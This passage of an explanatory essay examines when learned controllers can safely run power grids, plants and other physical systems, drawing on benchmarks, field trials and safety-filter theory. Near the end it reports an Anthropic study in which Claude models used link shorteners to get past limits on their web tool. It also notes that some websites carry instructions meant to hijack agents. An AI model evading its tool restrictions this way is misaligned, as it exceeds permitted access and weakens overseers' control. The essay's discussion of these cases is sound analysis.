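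Simple rules also made a large difference in the RL2Grid benchmark. Marchesini and colleagues tested three standard learning algorithms on the easiest switching task, with and without a rule that lets agents act only when a line is close to overload. On the 14-substation grid, the rule raised the best algorithm's average survival from 74% to 99% of a simulated month. Another algorithm improved from 7% to 86%, which is better than the best algorithm did without the rule. Without such a rule, an untrained agent keeps switching equipment even when the grid needs no help, and it has to learn to stop.

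On the larger grids, even the agents with rules survived at most 29% of the month. Agents that controlled generators instead of switches survived at most 25% on any grid. Marchesini and colleagues did not test an optimiser on the same tasks, so the benchmark doesn't show how conventional control would have done. They recommend considering solvers and methods that combine solvers with learning.

Safety constraints made these agents perform worse without making them safer. The team trained them on the 14-substation grid with the Lagrangian method. One version limited overloads, and another limited lost demand and split grids. The agents controlled the grid poorly and still frequently exceeded the limits. Their overloads were more severe than those of the unconstrained agents, probably because the constrained problem was too hard for the algorithm to optimise.

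### Tests on working plants

The cooling trials by DeepMind and Trane are the best field evidence for learned load control. Their savings of 9% and 13% show that a learning agent can still be useful under tight limits. But the trials compared the agent with a rule-based program, so they don't show whether a good predictive controller would have saved as much.

A trial that compares an agent with MPC would have to run for much longer, because the difference is likely to be smaller. Suppose a plant's daily energy use varies by σ after engineers correct for the weather, and they want to detect a saving of δ. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, each controller needs about

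n = 2 · (2.8 · σ/δ)² days

If σ is 10%, detecting a saving of 10% requires 16 days per controller. Detecting a saving of 3% requires 174 days per controller, so the whole trial would last almost a year. These figures assume that the days are independent, but a hot week or a long holiday affects several days in a row, so the trial would need to be longer.

Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of industrial control systems, reports a larger saving at a chemical plant in Japan. Its learning agent controlled a distillation column, which separates liquids by heating them, for 35 days in early 2022. By Yokogawa's figures, the agent used about 40% less steam than manual control. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently in 2023. Yokogawa says operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because existing automatic methods could not manage the column. If so, the plant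 is a good example of a learning agent succeeding where conventional control had failed. But the 40% is relative to manual control, so it does not measure the saving over MPC.

Evidence for battery scheduling comes mostly from simulation. Ceusters and colleagues simulated a site with wind, solar, a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, and storage for heat and electricity. They checked each command against known limits and replaced any that failed with one from a simple rule-based controller. Before training, this fallback controller already brought the protected agent to 94.6% of the performance that an unprotected agent reached after training, while the unprotected agent started at 35.5%. After training, the protected agent reached 102.9%, so the protection did not reduce performance in this simulation.

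### What a safety filter costs

A filter often does reduce performance, and the loss can come from the limit itself, from extra caution in the filter, or from the way the agent was trained. Suppose the transformer from the earlier example has 300 kilowatts to spare, and a car park needs 450 kilowatt-hours between 3 and 6 am. Electricity costs 20 cents in the first hour, 10 in the second and 30 in the third:

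| Agent | 3–4 am | 4–5 am | 5–6 am | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 kWh | 450 kWh | 0 kWh | €45 |
| Filter added after training | 0 kWh | 300 kWh | 150 kWh | €75 |
| Trained with the filter | 150 kWh | 300 kWh | 0 kWh | €60 |

An agent trained without the filter learns to wait for the cheapest hour. If engineers add the filter later, it cuts the agent's request from 450 to 300 kilowatts, and the agent has to buy the rest at the highest price. An agent trained with the filter learns to start earlier. The transformer's limit costs €15 a night, and adding the filter after training costs another €15. MPC with the same forecast would find the €60 schedule straight away, so engineers can use it to measure how much of the loss comes from poor training.

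An agent that doesn't account for its filter can also behave erratically. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which such agents kept requesting unsafe commands. The filter overrode them each time, and the system swung back and forth, an effect known as chattering.

A cautious filter adds a loss that training cannot remove, because the agent can't use the capacity reserved as a safety margin. Suppose the errors in the transformer's demand forecast follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 kilowatts. A margin that covers 95% of cases takes up 33 kilowatts, or 11% of the spare capacity. Covering 99.9% takes up 62 kilowatts, and reducing the risk to one in a million takes up 95 kilowatts, almost a third. Google accepted a similar loss when it kept its cooling system within a narrow operating range.

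Oh and colleagues, from Jaime Fisac's group at Princeton University, argue that filtering itself need not reduce performance in the long run. Their proof treats the filter φ as part of the plant. When the agent proposes action a in state s, the plant receives φ(s, a), and the agent earns the reward

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The argument then has three steps:

1. A perfect filter changes only unsafe actions. Any policy that is already safe therefore passes through unchanged and earns the same reward as before.
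2. Any other policy becomes safe once the filter has corrected it, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy.
3. The highest possible reward with the filter therefore equals the highest possible reward of any safe policy. A learning algorithm that reliably finds the best policy for an ordinary decision process will also find it here.

In the car-park example, the theorem guarantees that the agent can reach €60, but not €45, because the €45 schedule overloads the transformer. The benchmark is always the best policy that never breaks a limit, so an agent that risks breaking one may still do better.

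The theorem holds only under demanding conditions. The filter must be built from the largest possible invariant safe set and pass every action that keeps the plant inside it. Training must start inside the set, and neither the plant nor the filter may change over time. As Oh and colleagues acknowledge, the standard method for calculating the set works only for plants with up to about six continuous measurements. A grid has far more, and it also changes over time as demand grows, equipment changes, and other learning agents potentially update their policies. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long training takes.

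The team tested approximate filters on a simulated car in two tasks: reaching a goal without hitting a wall or pillars, and following a circle quickly inside a wall. One filter used a neural network's estimate of which states were safe, and it did not prevent every violation. The other simulated each action, followed by a fallback policy that tried to stop the car safely. It prevented every violation in five training runs of each task. Agents trained with either filter ended up performing at least as well as an agent trained without one, and the stopping filter also made learning much faster in the circle task.

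That filter works because a stopped car is safe. A power grid cannot simply stop, so its filter will usually have to forbid some safe actions. Engineers can estimate how much performance this caution sacrifices by running an optimiser on recorded days, once with the filter's limits and once with the plant's actual limits.

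## Which properties of a domain make the approach feasible?

The stopping filter worked because a stopped car is safe. Other safeguards depend on other properties of the plant and its surroundings. Together, the safeguards require eight conditions: known physics, hazards that people can list and measure, commands with a bounded effect, a plant slower than the check and the fallback, a safe state to retreat to, reversible errors, conditions that change slowly, and no adversary. Few domains meet all eight, so engineers have to know which safeguard fails when a condition is missing.

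### What engineers have to know

The physics counts as known here if a model can predict the plant's response with an error that engineers can bound. Without such a model, simulator training, safety filters and proofs all fail. Well-set command limits and protection relays still work, because they make no predictions while the plant runs.

A safeguard can check the plant only against limits that someone has written down. If a hazard is missing from the list, the reward, the filter, the relays and the proof all omit it, and only a person might notice the danger. A listed hazard without a sensor is nearly as bad, since no device can detect how close the plant is to the limit. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) reports that operators often take safety limits for granted and never specify them. Violations are also rare in a plant's records,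 so an agent cannot easily learn the missing limits from past data.

### What the plant has to tolerate

A limited action set protects the plant only if the worst sequence of permitted commands does tolerable harm. Even a very small set can fail this condition, since a power-line switch has only two positions but opening it can overload distant lines.

The plant must also be slow enough for the safeguards to act. As plants get faster, engineers first run out of time for a human decision, then for any filter that needs long calculations, and finally for the switch to a fallback controller. Only the trained policy and simple automatic protection remain. Su and colleagues put the response time for emergency grid control at 100–300 milliseconds. The greedy program takes about 2.8 milliseconds to simulate each action, so at that speed about 107 power-flow calculations fit into 300 milliseconds.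 A single N-1 check of a grid with 186 lines requires 187.

A fallback controller needs a safe state to which it can take the plant, and a predictive safety filter needs every plan to end in one. Without such a state, switching off the agent can be as dangerous as leaving it on. The same problem arises when the agent only gives advice, because refusing a suggestion is safe only if the plant can stay as it is for a while.

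Engineers can test a policy on the plant and correct it afterwards if its errors are reversible. If an error is permanent, the policy has to be good enough on its first attempt, and all the evidence that it is has to come from simulations, recordings and proofs.

### What has to stay the same

Models, safety margins and trial results all describe the plant as it was. If engineers need a month to notice a change and retrain and test the agent, they can keep up with changes that take a year but not a week. Even a plant that usually changes slowly can change suddenly. Luo and colleagues report that chillers lose efficiency over months or years as scale and dirt build up, then regain it as soon as someone cleans them. Recalibrating a sensor also shifts its readings at once. Su and colleagues warn that power-grid filters with fixed safety rules may need frequent redesign as the network's layout,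 equipment and regulations change.

Estimates of risk usually assume that nobody is looking for the policy's weak points. If a policy gives a harmful command in one state out of a million, and a new state arises at random every five minutes, the harmful one comes up about once in nine and a half years. An attacker who finds that state and can push the plant into it or fake the measurements can cause the harm at any time. A filter designed for the worst disturbance still works against an attacker who can only cause disturbances up to that size, but it fails against one who controls its measurements. The best defence is therefore protection that has its own sensors and no network connection.

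### Comparison with the nine challenges of real-world reinforcement learning

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester approached the problem from the side of the algorithm. They listed nine difficulties that a learning agent meets outside the laboratory, and most of them correspond to one of the eight conditions:

| Challenge for the agent | Related condition |
|---|---|
| Training from another controller's records | Known physics, since a simulator can replace the records |
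| Learning on the real plant from little data | Known physics and reversible errors |
| Many measurements and possible commands | None |
| Safety limits that it should never or rarely break | Hazards that people can list and measure |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Measured hazards and slow change |
| Unclear or conflicting goals in the reward | None |
| Operators who want explanations | None |
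| Decisions in real time | A plant slower than the check |
| Long or unknown delays | A plant slower than the check and the fallback |

Their list omits bounded commands, a state to retreat to and an adversary. They mention that a fallback controller may exist, but advise against explicitly relying on it. This is good advice for training, because the fallback will eventually fail an agent that depends on it. But for an engineer deciding whether to put an agent on a particular plant, the existence of a fallback is one of the most important facts.

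Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, tested two leading algorithms on simulated tasks that combined several of these challenges. Both failed quickly, even when each challenge was mild. Engineers should therefore be wary of a domain that falls slightly short on several conditions at once.

The challenges with no related condition mostly affect how well the agent performs. A domain can be safe even when the agent does its job badly, as a trial on a factory heating network in Darmstadt showed. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controlled a boiler, two units that produce both heat and electricity, and a heat store. Each of the four had three settings, and the agent chose one of the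 81 combinations every three minutes. If the water temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range, a rule-based controller took over until the temperature recovered.

On the real network, the agent ran stably but did worse than the rules it had replaced. It had cut the cost of energy from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour over 90 simulated days. Over three days of real operation, its cost was 8.6 cents, compared with 8.3 for the rules, and its shortfall in water temperature was 3.5°C, compared with 1.1°C. The simulator had predicted total electricity and gas use to within about 6%, which was evidently not accurate enough. The agent also had no forecasts and kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging instead of using it to take advantage of price changes. Three days is a short test, and the two controllers started from different conditions, but the result is consistent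 with *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which finds a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry.

### Load management at three scales

Load management can mean running one building's heat pump, charging a fleet of cars on one feeder, or helping to balance a country's supply and demand. The conditions become harder to meet as the scale increases.

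The approach is more feasible where the physics is known well enough to simulate. A building warms and cools slowly, and a few weeks of readings may be enough for a useful model. To model a feeder, engineers need to know the wiring, drivers' habits and how the equipment behaves. According to *Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance* (Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon, 2025), agents trained in ideal simulators fail on real networks because the simulators neglect details such as battery losses and sensor errors. If a car needs 14 kilowatt-hours and its battery stores only 90% of what the charger supplies, an agent that ignores the loss leaves the car 1.4 kilowatt-hours short. At national scale, the agent's model would also have to cover how millions of customers respond to prices.

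The approach is more feasible when a domain's hazards can be listed and measured. In a building, room temperatures and a few equipment limits cover most hazards. The limits on the feeder are equally clear, but many houses may have no meter that reports voltage in real time. Frequency is easy to measure anywhere on a national grid, but no single limit describes the harder dangers, which come from combinations of events, such as the voltage cascade in Spain.

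**Bounded commands.** If an office loses half a degree an hour when its heat pump is off, a one-hour pause can't do much harm. Two hundred cars charging at 7 kilowatts each would draw 1,400 kilowatts. If their feeder has only 300 kilowatts to spare, each charger needs a limit of 1.5 kilowatts, or they all need to share a 300-kilowatt limit. A national program needs a cap on how much load it can switch at once. If reserves can cover a sudden change of 1,500 megawatts, the program should never switch more than about 214,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each at the same time.

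The approach is more feasible when the system has a safe state to fall back to and enough time to reach it. The office can return to its thermostat and has hours to do so. A feeder's transformer overheats slowly, so the chargers can fall back to 1.5 kilowatts before it is damaged, although voltage can leave its limits within seconds. The national grid has only seconds to respond to a large shortage and no obvious safe command. For example, if an agent fails after pausing 200,000 chargers, restarting them together adds 1,400 megawatts almost instantly, while restarting them over an hour adds about 23 megawatts a minute, which other power sources can follow much more easily.

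The approach is more feasible where errors are reversible. A cold room can be warmed again, and an electric car that isn't charged by morning is a nuisance. But repeated overloads shorten a transformer's life, and a national blackout can kill people.

The approach is more feasible in a domain that **changes slowly**. New tenants or equipment occasionally change a building, and engineers usually know in advance. An electricity feeder can gain dozens of electric cars and solar panels in a few years. Marchesini and colleagues describe the operation of whole power grids as becoming faster, larger in scale and more uncertain as renewable sources grow. Other companies' agents may also change their policies at any time.

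The approach is more feasible when a domain has no adversary. Few people would gain from attacking one office's heating, but drivers on the feeder may claim to be leaving earlier than they are so they can charge first. A system that controls load across a country would attract attackers and companies looking for ways to profit from its rules.

Learning control therefore suits single buildings well. It can also suit a feeder if the chargers share a limit and the transformer has its own protection. In national balancing, an agent could reasonably plan slow changes within a cap, while conventional controls respond in the seconds after a failure. Su and colleagues similarly recommend starting with buildings, small local grids and load-management programs, then moving to regional grids, and only later to critical tasks such as keeping frequency stable.

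### Five domains compared

The table applies the same conditions to five other uses. Plasma control here means control on a research tokamak, and voltage control means control by inverters on a local network.

| Condition | Data-centre cooling | Plasma control | Voltage control | Emergency load shedding | Substation switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Partly: accurate plant simulators are rare | Mostly: magnetic forces are predictable, some instabilities are not | Mostly: the equations are simple, but wiring data may be wrong | Partly: stalled motors and inverters are hard to model | Partly: steady flows are predictable, the seconds after switching less so |
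| Hazards listed and measured | Mostly: sensors cover temperature and pressure, but engineers can miss limits | Mostly: sensors track the plasma, but disruptions have many causes | Partly: limits are clear, but some houses lack live meters | Mostly: rules say how fast voltage must recover | Partly: overloads are visible, possible cascades are not |
| Bounded commands | Yes: most settings have a tolerable range | No: small deviations grow by themselves | Yes, if rules limit how strongly inverters respond | Partly: a cap limits lost load, but shedding too little can be harmful | No: one switch can redirect flow on many lines |
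| Slower than check and fallback | Yes: there are usually minutes to act | No: there are only milliseconds | Partly: local rules are fast enough, a central check may not be | No: there is no time for a long check | Partly: overloads allow minutes, cascades only seconds |
| State to retreat to | Yes: a conventional program can take over | Partly: operators can end the experiment, but the shutdown has risks | Yes: inverters can use a fixed local rule | Partly: relays can take over after a short delay | Partly: the old layout may no longer be safe |
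| Reversible errors | Mostly: a warm hall cools down if the fallback acts in time | Mostly: operators can try again after a lost plasma | Mostly: brief deviations do little harm | Partly: customers get power back, but only after an outage | Partly: operators can close a switch but cannot undo a cascade |
| Slow change | Yes: wear takes months and the load is fairly steady | Partly: plasmas differ, mostly within known ranges | Partly: new cars and solar panels change the network | Partly: the mix of motors and inverters changes | No: outages and maintenance change the grid daily |
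| No adversary | Mostly: access can be restricted, but cloud links add risk | Mostly: a laboratory can isolate the controls | Partly: attackers may reach connected inverters | No: attackers would gain from disabling it | No: attackers could use it to cause a blackout |

Counting the favourable entries would be misleading, because a single "no" can rule out the safeguard an engineer planned to use. The entries also depend on the site. The cooling column would be less favourable for a shopping centre, where, as Luo and colleagues note, demand changes with the number of visitors.

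Substation switching is the hardest of the five, even though it has good simulators for steady flows. Its commands are also difficult to learn. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester point out that millions of related actions are much easier to learn than a couple of hundred unrelated ones. Cooling water to 44°F has almost the same effect as cooling it to 45°F, but the effect of one switch is a poor guide to the effect of another. This is a good reason to use switching agents as advisers first.

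### How one safeguard can stand in for another

A project can still go ahead without one of these conditions if another safeguard makes up for it. The DeepMind and Trane agent had no accurate simulator, so it learned on working cooling plants. The plants changed slowly, the permitted ranges kept bad commands from doing much harm, and the conventional program could take over.

The cooling plant's slow pace made the trials safer but left the agent with little data. An agent controlling a simulated plasma makes 10,000 decisions in one simulated second, as many as an agent controlling a cooling plant makes in about five weeks. Building managers expected the agent to match the conventional program within a few weeks. The team used engineers' knowledge to make up for some of the missing data.

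On the TCV tokamak, the most unstable plasma had a growth rate of more than 1,400 per second. A displacement of that plasma nearly tripled in about 0.7 milliseconds, or seven of the agent's decisions, so nobody could have checked its commands one by one. The approach was still feasible because the simulator was good and a failed experiment was acceptable, though losing the plasma in a fusion power plant would be much more serious. Past recordings could not easily have replaced the simulator. Degrave and colleagues doubt that they are varied enough, and few or none exist for new plasma shapes.

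Recorded data can be enough to train a controller when the plant has already run in many different ways. Su and colleagues describe DeepThermal, which learned to control combustion in coal-fired power stations entirely from one to two years of records. Its developers installed it at four large stations in China. In live trials, it raised combustion efficiency by up to 0.52% within about an hour. The trials lasted no more than an hour and a half, so they provide little evidence of how well the policy works as equipment wears or the coal changes.

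A safeguard can make up for a missing condition only if it doesn't depend on that condition. A safety filter that uses the same model as the simulator can't make up for poor knowledge of the physics, but a relay can, because it measures the plant directly. Similarly, a human check can't make up for a lack of time. If nobody has listed a hazard, adding automatic safeguards based on the same list doesn't help, and engineers need either a person with time to notice the danger or a setting in which the hazard can't arise.

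### Driving in mixed traffic

Cars that share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians meet some of the conditions. Engineers understand how a car steers and brakes, it has few controls, and most serious harms involve a collision. But it is hard to predict what other road users will do.

A guarantee has to assume some limit on other people's behaviour. Suppose a car needs 0.2 seconds to react and can slow down by 7 metres per second every second. At speed v, in metres per second, its stopping distance is

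d = 0.2·v + v² ÷ 14

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs nearly 17 metres to stop. If a pedestrian could step out from behind any parked car 5 metres ahead, the car would have to drive at about 25 kilometres an hour to be sure of stopping. Assuming that pedestrians stay on the pavement allows a higher speed, but the car is then no longer guaranteed to stop for a child who runs into the road.

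Stopping is usually a good fallback for a self-driving car, though it can be dangerous in a fast lane or on a railway crossing. Driving lacks other conditions that make the approach feasible, because injuries are irreversible and traffic changes from one second to the next. Developers can restore some of these conditions by restricting the car to mapped streets, low speeds and good weather, but they are then automating a smaller domain than driving in general.

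### General-purpose agents on the open internet

A general-purpose software agent uses a language model to carry out tasks by writing text, running programs and operating websites. Engineers cannot list every action it could take on the open internet. A single form with room for 20 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, has 10⁸⁰ possible entries. Engineers also cannot sort the actions into safe and unsafe in advance, because an entry that is harmless on a practice page may be harmful on a real one.

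The harms are just as hard to list, and there is no sensor for many of them, such as revealing a secret or misleading an official. No simulator reproduces every website and the people behind it. Websites change daily, and some contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. Operators can usually stop the agent safely, which is an advantage over a power grid, but they can't recall a message that someone has already read.

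Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on live websites during tests and internal work. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The cases that Anthropic had identified had minimal real-world impact. In one type of case, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for opening web pages. Such a workaround defeats a limited action set because the agent reaches a forbidden result through permitted commands.

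Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This replaces an open setting with a bounded one, in which engineers can control what the agent reaches. The restriction suits testing but would remove much of the value of an agent whose job is to use the web.

### Building narrow controllers with general agents

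A general agent can be useful in a plant without operating it. Dalrymple proposes using the most advanced AI systems to produce narrower ones, each designed for a specific setting such as one power grid. Besides grid control, the Safeguarded AI programme has funded work on models of drug manufacturing and on the design of clinical trials.

Suppose a general agent designs a voltage rule for the inverters on a feeder. It works on a computer with no connection to the network and produces the rule as a small neural network. A separate program then checks that the slope of every inverter's response stays above zero and below the proven maximum. Engineers discard any rule that fails, so even if the agent tries thousands of strange designs, only a rule that passes can reach the inverters. The eight conditions then have to hold only for the feeder, not for everything the agent could do.

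This is a strong reply to the claim that general-purpose AI has no place in physical control. But people still have to make sure the safety requirement and the model fit the real feeder, and a better design process cannot give the plant a property it lacks.
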